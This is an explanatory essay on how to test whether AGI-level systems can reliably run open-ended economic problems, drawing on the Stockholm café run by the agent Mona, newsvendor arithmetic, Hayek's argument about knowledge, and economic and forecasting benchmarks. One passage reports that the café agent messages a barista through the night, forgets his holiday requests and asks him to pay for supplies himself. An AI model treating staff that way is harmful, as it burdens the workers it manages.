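# Whether AGI-Level Systems Could Handle Real Economic Problems Reliably, and How to Judge the Evidence

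## What is being claimed and how it can be put to a test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches skilled people across most intellectual work, rather than only at a single task such as chess. Some people claim that such a system would be economically competent. The weak form of the claim is that it would be a useful assistant in a business. The strong form is that an owner or an official could give it an open-ended economic problem and rely on the outcome. A problem is open-ended if it comes with a goal, such as making a profit, but without the relevant facts, a list of options or a point at which the job ends. Examples include running a shop and dividing a budget among competing departments.

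Suppose a small café spends 300 euros a day on rent and wages and sells each cup for 3 euros more than its ingredients cost. A student asked in an exam how many cups the café must sell each day to break even can calculate 300 ÷ 3 = 100. Someone managing the café for a year can use the same formula but isn't given the numbers. How many people walk in depends on the price, the weather and how the bakery across the street responds. Nobody marks the manager's answer either, so the manager learns whether it was right from the bank balance, months after signing the lease.

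In spring 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, put an AI system nicknamed Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm, where human baristas brew and serve the coffee (Brooks, 2026, *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe*). Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* put the early trade at 50 to 80 curious customers a day, but curiosity is a poor guide to trade the following winter. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on the first week of ordering, when Mona bought 120 eggs for a café that has no stove. Mona then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. An exam question would have mentioned the missing stove, but nobody in a real kitchen thinks to write that down.

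Mona is an agent, a language model (software that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text) acting in a loop. It chooses a tool, such as email or a supplier's order form, sees the result and chooses again. The software around the model, which gives it tools, memory, instructions and checks, is called the scaffold, and it can change a test score considerably. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a test of design work in which agents used a Linux desktop. Photoshop does not run on Linux, so the agents had to use a weaker program, and any low score is partly due to the desktop. Testers call the effort to get a model's best performance elicitation, and poor elicitation makes a system look less able than it is.

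A tester therefore has to decide whether to test the model alone or the whole system, including its tools. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, though they concede that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. It is the right choice for the café because the owner will rely on the whole system.

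A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different systems face the same test. Its scores mean little without a baseline, which is the result of a comparison strategy such as a person's decisions, a fixed rule ("reorder whatever sold yesterday") or doing nothing. A café that loses 5,000 euros in a year has done comparatively well if experienced managers on the same street lost 10,000. The choice of people also matters. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working from the same instructions and with the same tools as the AI. That baseline is sensible for general cognition but low for running a café, since most adults have never bought supplies wholesale.

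The last basic term is the horizon, which is how long a task runs, in working time or simulated days, before its outcome is known. Brand and Burnham reviewed three benchmarks of paid digital work, whose tasks take people about 2, 7 and 29 hours on average. A full-time year in the café is about 2,000 hours.

### General intelligence and economic work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Proving that systems meet this definition would require comparing their output with that of humans across paid work and finding the systems ahead on more than half of it. The charter does not specify whether to measure that share by jobs, hours or wages, and the choice could change the result.

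A further difficulty is that a system produces economic value only once somebody deploys it, and law or custom may keep a capable system out of use. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) point this out in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI". They would count what a system could do, whether or not it is deployed. OpenAI has since given the term "AGI" less prominence, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

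Nils Nilsson, a leading AI researcher, proposed a more down-to-earth test in 2005, the "employment test," which the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes at length. AI programs pass if they can do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the measure of progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines perform acceptably. His sample list includes lodging manager and retail salesperson, as well as dishwasher and roofer's helper. He expected colleagues to object that this was far too difficult, and answered that humans do all of those jobs.

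Nilsson's standard is lower than OpenAI's in that a machine only has to do acceptable work, not outperform people, but higher in that it includes physical work. An agent that does a café's ordering while people pour the coffee might earn credit for the manager's job, but not for the dishwasher's. Nilsson does not specify in the quoted passage how long a machine must hold a job before it counts as having performed it, which matters because a lodging manager can do well for ten months and bankrupt the hotel in the eleventh.

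Other definitions use breadth of ability instead of economic criteria. Morris and colleagues grade systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. Their "Competent AGI", the level they think best fits most older uses of the term "AGI", must reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. "Skilled" means that on a bookkeeping task, for example, the system is compared with people who can keep books. The tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

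A critic can refute a claim to this level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. The claim is supported if the system passes the great majority of a benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks. Morris and colleagues do not provide the benchmark or an exact pass mark. They say OpenAI's definition would fall two levels higher on their scale, at "Exceptional AGI", the 99th percentile.

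*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is more specific, defining AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten broad abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence testing, including reasoning, working memory and mathematics, each worth 10% of the total score. A score of 100% counts as proof of AGI. The paper states that the score measures human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and does not directly predict automation.

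How much of the original question remains open depends on the definition of AGI. Under OpenAI's wording, an AGI that could not handle economic work would be almost a contradiction in terms, although "most" work might leave out management. Under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, a system could score 100% and still bankrupt a café it was running, and only a trial would show whether it does. The breadth definitions are therefore a better starting point for learning from the tests. On this approach, a system is AGI-level if it matches skilled people across most intellectual work, roughly the "Competent" grade, and whether it succeeds economically is left for the tests to determine.

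In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used several families of AGI definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The performance-based family supported the claim and the psychometric family did not. The claim could not be judged under the economic family, for lack of evidence that the systems replace human labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve limited weight, but the evidence on labour would be missing whoever did the scoring.

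### Four claims in one

The statement that an AGI-level system could handle real economic problems reliably contains four claims: the system understands the problem, can act on it, does so reliably, and does so without supervision. People tend to offer evidence for one of these claims as if it supported all four.

Suppose a café's fresh tomatoes keep spoiling. A system understands the problem if it can explain that the café buys more tomatoes than it can sell before they spoil, and that smaller, more frequent deliveries would help. It may still be unable to fix the problem because it can't complete the supplier's order form. With a form that works, it can get the tomatoes delivered, but every couple of months it buys canned ones for the fresh sandwiches instead. (The Stockholm agent bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for this purpose, according to the account Willison quotes.) Now suppose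 the sandwiches are right every week for a year, but only because a barista reads each order before it goes out and removes the odd ones. The café is reliable, but nobody knows whether the system would be without the barista's checks.

The claims that a system can understand economic problems, act on them, and do so reliably need different evidence. Answers and forecasts that somebody can check are enough to test understanding, a finished piece of work is enough to test action, and reliability can only be tested by repeating the task. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can produce wildly different results on the same task, especially when the task has many steps, so a single success shows little more than that success is possible. The number of repetitions needed depends on how bad the worst result would be.

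Evidence about supervision is the hardest to get, because it requires a record of every time a person intervened or stood ready to. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that AI agents now run real businesses without a single human decision-maker. Yet in the Nova News report on the Stockholm café, the company praises the salary Mona offered a barista and says it would have intervened if the offer had been bad. Someone who monitors wage decisions and can veto them is a decision-maker, even if they never use the veto.

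An agent can work without supervision and still consult people. Morris and colleagues keep capability and autonomy on separate scales, and their description of a fully autonomous AI includes consulting people at the right times. An agent has failed if it relies on the owner to notice a five-year lease, but not if it calls the owner before signing one.

The four claims do not strictly build on one another, though. A rule that reorders whatever sold yesterday acts consistently and on its own, without any understanding. It works until the day before a public holiday, when demand changes. Understanding is worth testing separately because it affects how a system handles cases that nobody has tried yet.

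There is also the matter of what counts as an acceptable result. The barista whom Nova News interviewed called his pay good, but he also said that Mona messages him through the night, forgets when he has asked for holiday and often wants him to pay for supplies with his own money. None of this need show up in the profit. A testable version of the claim has to settle such things in advance, for instance as follows:

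- The system receives a furnished café, 50,000 euros and ordinary business software, and runs the café for a year with no human override.
- It does this in ten cafés. In at least nine, its operating result (sales minus running costs, before set-up costs and the cost of the model itself) is no worse than that of the median experienced manager in a comparable café.
- It runs out of cash in none of them and breaks no labour law.

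The exact numbers are arbitrary, and an owner with more to lose would set them higher. But without numbers like these, no result could count against the claim.

### From exam questions to real shops

No one has run that trial. The existing tests are cheaper and differ in how much of the real job they include.

Exam questions and forecasts are the tests furthest from actual work. Exam questions give the tester full control, since the answers are known and the test can be repeated as often as needed. Forecasts involve real events, but the tester has to wait for the outcome and cannot rerun the same period. The computer scientist Ernest Davis warns in a chapter for the OECD that exams written for people can give misleading results for an AI, because they were designed to distinguish one person from another. A food-hygiene exam, for example, does not test whether a candidate would notice a missing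 stove, because every human candidate would. The OECD notes that even AI researchers cannot say clearly how benchmark results relate to performance in real situations.

In tests built on single paid tasks, the AI produces something a client might buy, such as a price quotation or a set of product images, instead of an exam answer. There is no answer key, so the tester relies on expert judgement or a marking scheme. The tasks are still simplified. In the benchmarks that Brand and Burnham examined, the agent gets one fixed prompt, delivers once, cannot go back to the client, and works in isolation from any company's wider policies or strategy. They conclude that even very high scores would not show that AI could take over the professions concerned entirely.

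Simulated businesses add consequences that carry over from one day to the next, so a bad order in March leaves less cash in April. But their scores are harder to interpret, because the customers and rivals behave as a programmer assumed they would, and an agent that seems good at business may be exploiting the program.

Tests in real businesses involve actual customers, suppliers and inspectors, but they are hard to repeat or to compare like with like. Examples are Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to give an AI $100,000 and see whether it can make a million, and the Stockholm café, which is billed as a "controlled experiment" according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Separating the manager's skill from the effect of the location would take several cafés rather than one, some of them with human managers.

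None of these tests has been run on a system that researchers agree to call AGI, because as of October 2026 no such system exists. Any conclusion about AGI-level systems is therefore an extrapolation from results on their predecessors. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes a 2024 interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected this kind of disagreement, saying that people would probably not agree on the month or even the year AGI arrived.

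The scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025 give an idea of how far such an extrapolation can be trusted. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, reached 27% of their AGI score, and GPT-5, from 2025, reached 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, which covers things like recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation. Extending the trend in the total score would suggest that the remaining gaps will close within a few years, but it would not show when the memory score will rise. A café manager who has to keep track of holiday requests depends on that kind of memory. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and may score differently.

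## Which abilities an open-ended economic problem demands

Memory is one of several abilities that a café manager needs and an exam candidate can often do without. The manager needs the others because the problem is open-ended. The manager has to find the facts and act even when some of the odds are unknown. Results are hard to learn from because they arrive late and depend partly on luck. Customers, staff and rivals respond to whatever the manager does, and some of the people involved would gain from misleading the manager. The thousands of decisions made over a year also have to fit together. These abilities differ greatly from calculation, as even a single order of sandwiches shows.

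### Ordering sandwiches

A sandwich costs the café 1 euro and sells for 4. The café has to choose how many to order before it opens, and leftovers are worthless. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one.

A café that orders one more sandwich gains 3 euros if it sells and loses 1 euro if it doesn't. The expected gain (0.25 × 3) equals the expected loss (0.75 × 1) when the chance of a sale is one in four, so the extra sandwich is worth ordering if its chance of selling is higher than that. The best order is therefore the 75th percentile of demand, the number that demand exceeds on only a quarter of days.

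Suppose demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 20 and 60 sandwiches a day. The 75th percentile is 50. If the café orders 50, it sells 38.75 sandwiches on average, which brings in 155 euros. The order costs 50 euros, so the expected profit is 105 euros. A manager who didn't know the formula might order the average demand, 40, for an expected profit of 100 euros, which is 5 euros a day less.

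Now suppose the manager is wrong about demand on the street, and it is really between 5 and 25 sandwiches. An order of 50 sells 15 on average and earns 60 − 50 = 10 euros. The best order was 20, which has an expected profit of 37.50 euros. Someone who knew the true range but not the formula could have ordered the average of 15 and expected to make 35. In this example, the formula adds a few euros a day, while knowing demand adds more than 25.

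### What the formula leaves out

To estimate demand, the manager could count passers-by or ask the previous tenant for old till receipts. But nobody provides a list of the facts worth looking for, which is why the Stockholm agent ordered eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Boettke, Candela and Truitt, in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, treat recognising a problem as a skill that, like cycling, people can use without being able to describe fully how they do it. They take the idea from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who was puzzled that anyone can search for the solution to a problem. If you know what you are looking for, there is no problem, and if you don't, you can't expect to find it. His answer was that people recognise a solution when they see it.

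An agent also has to think of using the facts it has. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* retells a story by the economist Israel Kirzner, in which a mother pays a travelling salesman five dollars for a toy that calms her teething child. She then sees that the toy is just a clear container of marbles, which she could have made in her own kitchen for less than a dollar. She already knew everything she needed to make it, but it hadn't occurred to her to use that knowledge. An agent with a year of sales records may likewise never think to order more sandwiches on Fridays.

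Even a thorough search leaves some things unknown. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. He wrote that measurable uncertainty "is not in effect an uncertainty at all" (quoted in Econlib's *Risk versus Uncertainty, or Mr. Slate versus Great-Aunt Matilda*). A café that breaks about ten glasses a month can budget for ten without knowing which ones will break. But it can't measure the odds that the new office building across the street will fill with people who buy lunch, because that happens once and there is no record to count from. The newsvendor formula needs a percentile, so it only works for risk. Under uncertainty, a sensible manager pays to keep options open, for example by taking a shorter lease at a higher rent.

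The legal scholar Cass Sunstein expects AI to face two limits on prediction, according to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025). Some outcomes, such as a coin flip, depend on too many variables to calculate. Others arise from complex systems, whose parts influence one another. The coin flip is less of a worry for a business because its odds are known, and a firm exposed to thousands of flips can plan for the average. Complex systems are closer to Knight's uncertainty, in which the odds are unknown. Human managers face both limits too, so neither alone is a reason to prefer a human.

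How quickly a manager can correct a mistake depends on the feedback. In the sandwich example, true demand is below 20 on three days out of four, so a manager who thought it was never below 20 would probably notice the mistake on the first day. Ordering too little is harder to notice, because the till doesn't record customers who leave without a sandwich. With an order of 10, the café would sell out on three days out of four and make 27.50 euros a day, 10 euros less than it could.

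Random variation can hide small improvements. Suppose demand varies between 20 and 60 and a better recipe raises the average from 40 to 42. That is worth 6 euros a day, or over 2,000 euros a year. But the manager would have to sell each recipe for roughly 270 days before the difference reached two standard errors, enough to distinguish it clearly from chance. By then the season, the prices and perhaps the bakery across the street would have changed. A five-year lease gives only one result, when it ends.

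Customers also react to the manager's decisions. Suppose the café sells 40 sandwiches at lunchtime for 4 euros each and occasionally, without notice, offers the leftovers at half price after four o'clock. This sells 8 more sandwiches and brings in an extra 16 euros. Judging by the sales records, a daily offer looks worthwhile. But once the offer is daily, 10 of the lunchtime customers learn to wait for the half-price sandwiches, and the café loses 20 euros on them, more than the 16 it gains from the extra sales.

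In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past economic data can change when government policy changes, a point now known as the Lucas critique. Economists had found, for instance, that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, and some concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by allowing higher inflation. Lucas objected that the people in the data had been responding to the policy of their time and would behave differently under a new one. He accepted that models built on such patterns could still be useful for short-term forecasts. So a system with an excellent forecasting record may still be wrong about what will happen when it changes a price itself.

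Some people respond to an agent by trying to mislead it. A supplier may claim that coffee is about to run short to get a larger order. Ordinary errors tend to cancel out, as when some customers overstate how often they will come and others understate it. But suppliers with the same interest will mislead in the same direction, so asking ten of them doesn't help much. People also learn which deceptions work. Someone who finds an excuse that gets a refund from the agent can use it again the next day and tell their friends.

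Finally, a series of individually sensible decisions can add up to ruin. A café with 3,000 euros in the bank can afford a new grinder for 2,000 or an advertising campaign for 2,000. An agent that checks each purchase against the bank balance before either bill has come in will approve both. One way to keep decisions consistent is to put a value on whatever is scarce. If an hour of oven time earns 12 euros from pastries, then toasted sandwiches that need the oven for half an hour have to earn at least 6, and the café can decide whether to sell them without rethinking the whole menu. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), by the economist Friedrich Hayek, argues that even a single mind that knew everything about a small economy would have to work with values of this kind, and that in a real economy prices serve this purpose.

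### Hayek's argument about knowledge

Hayek argued against central planning, in which one authority directs an entire economy, because no single mind ever has all the relevant information. He granted that with that information, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic. The sandwich formula is an example of such logic.

Experts can gather general scientific knowledge in one place. But economic life also depends on what Hayek called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", which is scattered among many people. His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent who knows about little except temporary opportunities. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, and Hayek held that economic problems arise only because things change. It is also lost in statistics that lump together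 items that differ in place and quality. A national count of idle ovens, for example, would include broken ones. Some of this knowledge is what Polanyi later called tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot put into words.

Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide. That person still needs to know how their decisions fit with everyone else's, which prices help them work out. If a source of tin fails, tin becomes more expensive and its users economise, although hardly any of them know why. In *AI at Your Side*, Galiani gives the example of a coffee shop owner who can adjust once she knows that coffee costs more, without hearing about the drought in Brazil or the closed port that raised the price.

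### Whether AI weakens the argument

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens Hayek's case for leaving economic decisions to people with local knowledge. AI turns that knowledge into data that a head office can copy, and it lets the head office process more information.

The model has a headquarters and local managers, as in a café franchise. A manager has more reason to put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes if they own the café and would keep it if the franchise deal fell through. Central ownership weakens that incentive but allows headquarters to coordinate the branches. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and let α be the share of the ordinary return that the manager could still get without headquarters. With two managers, central ownership is sure to be more efficient if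 λ > 1 + 3α. For example, if managers could get half the ordinary return by themselves, this condition is met when coordination multiplies the return by more than 2.5.

This holds only if the managers' knowledge can move to headquarters. If it can't, local ownership is always better in the model, which is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's version of Hayek's conclusion. The condition also depends on processing capacity. If headquarters can handle only K of its N branches, the condition becomes λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)). For 100 cafés, again with α at one half, a headquarters that can handle 20 of them needs a λ of about 7.6, while one that can handle all 100 needs about 1.5. These numbers are illustrative, and the model is a better guide to the direction of change than to its size.

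Retail chains began centralising decisions long before language models. In the 1980s, a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores by satellite in 1987, and central managers began deciding what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite both as early evidence of centralisation. The examples also show that a head office can make the sandwich decision without being in the shop, as long as people there carry it out.

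The economist Avi Goldfarb replied that AI could just as well strengthen the local manager. He points out in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that much of a franchise's unwritten knowledge, in marketing and supply for example, is at headquarters, while the local routines are already in the franchise manual. AI could give a restaurant owner the demand forecasts and stock control that used to require a large company. Goldfarb also has doubts about drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of a firm.

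Acemoglu (2023), an essay also published in Khaleej Times as *Would AI-enabled communism work*, raises a different objection. Acemoglu argues that Hayek was concerned with adapting to change and creating new information, so processing existing information faster leaves much of the problem unsolved. Better information also doesn't make a planner benevolent. Stalin had enough of it during the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, and used it to extract grain. But Acemoglu doesn't think markets are safe from centralisation either, because a few large companies lead the development of AI and much of humanity could end up getting its information from the same model.

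The point about creating information is the hardest for centralisers to answer. *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (Boettke and Candela, 2023) argues that computation can't replace the discoveries that competition produces. The Cosmos Institute illustrates this with the Walkman. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979. On this view, no amount of data would have revealed the demand beforehand, because the product helped to create it. The example would be more persuasive with a count of the products that companies launched despite similar research and that failed.

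Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have a good answer to the problem of unspoken knowledge. A system can learn a skill from recordings of people using it, without anybody putting the skill into words. Self-driving cars are an example, since Polanyi cited driving as a skill that theory can't replace. The Cosmos Institute accepts the example but thinks business is different. It describes a bank manager who senses something is wrong when a local business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. A transcript of the meeting would leave out the handshake and some of the pauses, and whoever set up the recording would already have decided what mattered. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that machine learning can fail in rare situations with little data, though they expect such exceptions to shrink.

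A system could also create knowledge by trial. An AI running a hundred cafés could add a new sandwich to the menu in five of them and see whether it sells. But it would learn something only because the customers were spending their own money and could have gone to the bakery instead. This answers the objection for a company, but a planner who had abolished the market would have no such customers to learn from. The dispute about planners continues, and Dapprich and Greenwood argue in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate* that advances in computing do affect whether socialist planning is feasible.

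### Planning an economy and running one firm

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported on Thinking Machines, an AI company that cites Hayek. The company argued that central planning fails because productive knowledge is local and private, and that a centralised intelligence would face the same challenge. DBx (2026), on the economics blog Café Hayek, added that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. These arguments are about coordinating a whole economy, so someone could accept them and still use an AI to run a single business, such as a café.

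People often confuse the claim that no single system could plan an economy with the claim that a system could not run one firm. A planner would have to replace the market, whereas a firm takes part in it and gets a great deal of information from prices. The price of coffee, for example, already reflects a drought or a closed port, so a café manager only has to know local conditions. Boettke and colleagues see no reason to think that a planner would make better use of AI than many separate firms would, and they expect firms to have similar computing power. If anything, their argument supports using AI in firms.

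Hayek's argument has some bearing on the single firm because it suggests where an agent will be weak. An agent that works through email and sales records will miss what the staff know but never write down. But Hayek said that local knowledge is useful only if the person who has it makes the decision or actively cooperates in it, and an agent can seek that cooperation. It can ask the barista which regulars are away in August, though it can't ask about something that neither of them has thought of.

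Dividing a public budget is somewhere in between. A city can buy asphalt at a market price, but nobody pays a price for a safer junction, and the departments that know most about what is needed are the ones asking for the money. Ludwig von Mises, who began the debate on socialist planning in 1920, argued that without market prices for capital goods a planner can't tell whether steel adds more value in railways or in hospitals. Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025) quotes Marian Tupy and Peter Boettke making the same argument against AI planners. The argument applies in part to a city, whether an AI or a human finance director divides the budget, because the city has market prices for what it buys but not for what it provides.

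Alex Tabarrok, the economist who wrote the Marginal Revolution post, adds that millions of AI agents will be buying and selling, and that the economy will become more complex as they become more capable. A better forecasting system may therefore give the café an advantage only until the bakery gets one too, after which each system has to predict what the other will do.

### Does intelligence bring commercial competence?

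One could argue that an AGI-level system should be able to run a business because it is good at most intellectual work, and running a business consists largely of such work, including forecasting, bargaining and keeping accounts. This argument makes a separate analysis of the required abilities seem unnecessary.

Even if "most" includes management, the argument has a gap. A newcomer who knows the formula but is wrong about demand makes 10 euros a day from sandwiches, while an experienced seller who has never seen the formula makes 35. The difference comes from knowledge of the street, which intelligence doesn't supply. Intelligence can help the newcomer catch up, by noticing the leftovers and working out what to try next. So the argument is fairly strong for decisions that a system can repeat and check, like the daily order, but much weaker for the lease, where the evidence comes only after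 the money is spent.

Experience with people supports the same conclusion. Hayek called it common knowledge in business that firms with the same technical facilities produce at very different costs, and that an inefficient manager can easily waste the margin on which profit depends. If competence followed from general intelligence alone, we would expect results to vary less among people able enough to be put in charge.

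Defenders of AI can argue that it is unfair to dismiss a system because its café lost money, since most capable people would also fail if someone handed them a business. It is hard to establish that most would fail, because owners also close businesses to retire or to take a better job. But dismissing the system for the loss alone would be unfair either way, because it should be compared with a competent person who has the same resources.

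The human baseline has to include people whose businesses failed. Suppose ten managers open cafés. Five close after losing 20,000 euros each, and five survive and earn 10,000 each, so the ten average a loss of 5,000. A system that breaks even has done worse than the survivors but better than the whole group, and comparing it only with established cafés would hide the second result. A fair test would also allow the system to decline to open the café, because an experienced manager who sees the rent might do the same.

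Giving an agent and a human manager "the same resources" is hard, because the manager can walk into the kitchen and look around, while the agent may have only email and a supplier's order form. To find out whether the agent's judgement is as good as a person's, a tester could make the manager work remotely with the same messages and forms. An owner deciding whom to hire has no reason to restrict the manager this way, and would compare the agent with a manager working in person, counting salary as well as sales.

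## Testing whether a system understands an economy

A system that orders 50 sandwiches for the café may have worked out that the 75th percentile of demand is best, or it may remember the newsvendor problem from a textbook in its training data. A test whose questions or answers were in the training data is called contaminated, and it measures memory.

One remedy is to change the rules. Suppose the café now has to pay a waste company 1 euro for every leftover sandwich. An unsold sandwich then costs 2 euros instead of 1, so the best order falls to the 60th percentile of demand, which is 44 sandwiches if demand is between 20 and 60. A system that still answers 50 has probably remembered the example without following the reasoning.

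Similarly, a forecasting test is unreliable if the answer is already available to the model. Text from 2025 may include the price of coffee in 2024, so if a model trained on that text "forecasts" the price correctly, this isn't evidence that it can forecast. Even if the training data ends before the event, a search tool may return an article written afterwards. For this reason, *AI forecasting in 2026* treats papers in which models beat top forecasters on already resolved questions as inconclusive. It is safer to ask about events that haven't happened yet, or to invent a market that no text describes.

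### From textbook questions to unfamiliar markets

In *STEER*, Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) divided economic rationality into 64 elements, such as ignoring sunk costs (money that is gone whatever you decide) and choosing the best response to an opponent's move. They wrote templates for 49 of these elements, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo turned the templates into 24,500 multiple-choice questions at up to 13 levels of difficulty. GPT-4 Turbo did best of the 14 models they tested. It was excellent up to level 5 and decent up to level 7, but from level 9 it did no better than guessing.

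Those scores are out of date, but the benchmark is still useful for testing the same element in different fields, such as finance and medicine. A tester can look at a model's worst field instead of its average. A model that correctly ignores sunk costs in finance but not in medicine has probably learned the wording of finance questions rather than the principle. A follow-up, *STEER-ME* (2025), covers microeconomics. Both benchmarks give the model all the numbers it needs, though.

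*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) withholds some of the numbers from the agents it tests. The agents act for 100 periods in a small artificial economy and can keep notes from one period to the next. A program generates the economy at random, so the agents can't have read the answer anywhere.

In the procurement task, the agent has a budget and a price list but doesn't know how useful each product is. After each purchase plan, it learns only how many workers the plan would support. With two categories of product, that number is found by multiplying the categories' total usefulness together and taking the square root. A plan with 9 units of usefulness from coffee machines and 4 from furniture supports √(9 × 4) = 6 workers, while one with 13 units from coffee machines and no furniture supports none. The agent has to work out the usefulness of up to 100 products from these worker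 counts.

In the scheduling task, the agent has to match up to 50 workers with 50 jobs without knowing which workers suit which jobs. After each attempt, it learns of a few worker-job pairs in which both sides would be better off matched with each other. In the pricing task, it sets prices for up to ten products while customers' price sensitivity changes in a regular pattern that it has to discover.

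Fish and colleagues ran each model on 12 random versions of every task at each difficulty level. At the hardest level of procurement, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview averaged 99.6% of the best possible result and found the best plan in 8 of the 12 versions. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best at scheduling. Across eight models released between May 2024 and November 2025, scores at the hardest level rose by about 41 percentage points a year in procurement, 50 in scheduling and 18 in pricing.

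The slower progress in pricing matters because that task is the closest to running a shop. The pricing score includes the profit from all of the last 50 periods, whereas the procurement score uses only the best of the 100 plans, although a real café would have to pay for the other 99 too. The pricing score still excludes the first 50 periods, when a real shop might run out of money.

Still, EconEvals is good evidence that recent models can learn how an unfamiliar market works by experimenting. But demand in this market follows a formula, and nobody lies. The tools also show the agent what kinds of information exist, so it never has to work out which facts to look for.

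Some decisions have no single right answer, such as whether to give the best barista all the busy shifts or share them out equally. Fish and colleagues test models on these decisions separately. They measure whether a model favors efficiency or equality, whether it does so consistently, and whether it can achieve either goal when told to pursue only that one. Without the last check, incompetence could be mistaken for a preference for equality.

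### Forecasting real events

Tests on real events usually require probabilities and grade them with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a system gives an 80% chance that an office building will open by June, it scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the building opens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a system that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

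Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating their confidence. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who answers 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Answering 90% gives a worse expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as always answering 50%.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about events that are undecided when forecasts are submitted. "Dataset" questions ask how a series such as a share price will develop. "Market" questions, often about one-off events, come from forecasting platforms. These include prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. The benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. Its leaderboard adjusts Brier scores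 for question difficulty and converts them to an index, (1 − √Brier) × 100, on which constant answers of 50% score 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

In April 2026 the superforecasters still led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. By July several systems had probably caught up, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark. The leading system, from Cassi AI, uses several language models to break a question into smaller ones and search for recent news. The test for a difference between Cassi and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. The data are therefore compatible with equal accuracy but don't prove it, because a test on a small sample can miss a real difference.

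The human forecasts are a weak benchmark. The superforecasters made them once, in July 2024, and the institute accepts that extrapolating from them becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

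It is also unclear how much the systems work out for themselves, because ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent market price for each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that copying this price would score 70.93. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than copying and none did significantly better. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and both beat the price when tested individually without this correction. The benchmark's baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it.

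A score of 51.5 is barely better than always answering 50%, so those models owed most of their success on market questions to other people's judgement. That would be fine for a café owner who wants to know about interest rates, but there is no prediction market for sandwich sales on one street. Dataset questions are a better guide to that problem because a forecaster can work from past figures, as a café with a year of till receipts could, though a new café would have none. In July, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions in the institute's preliminary results.

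On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Metaculus is a forecasting platform, and hundreds of entrants predicted things such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

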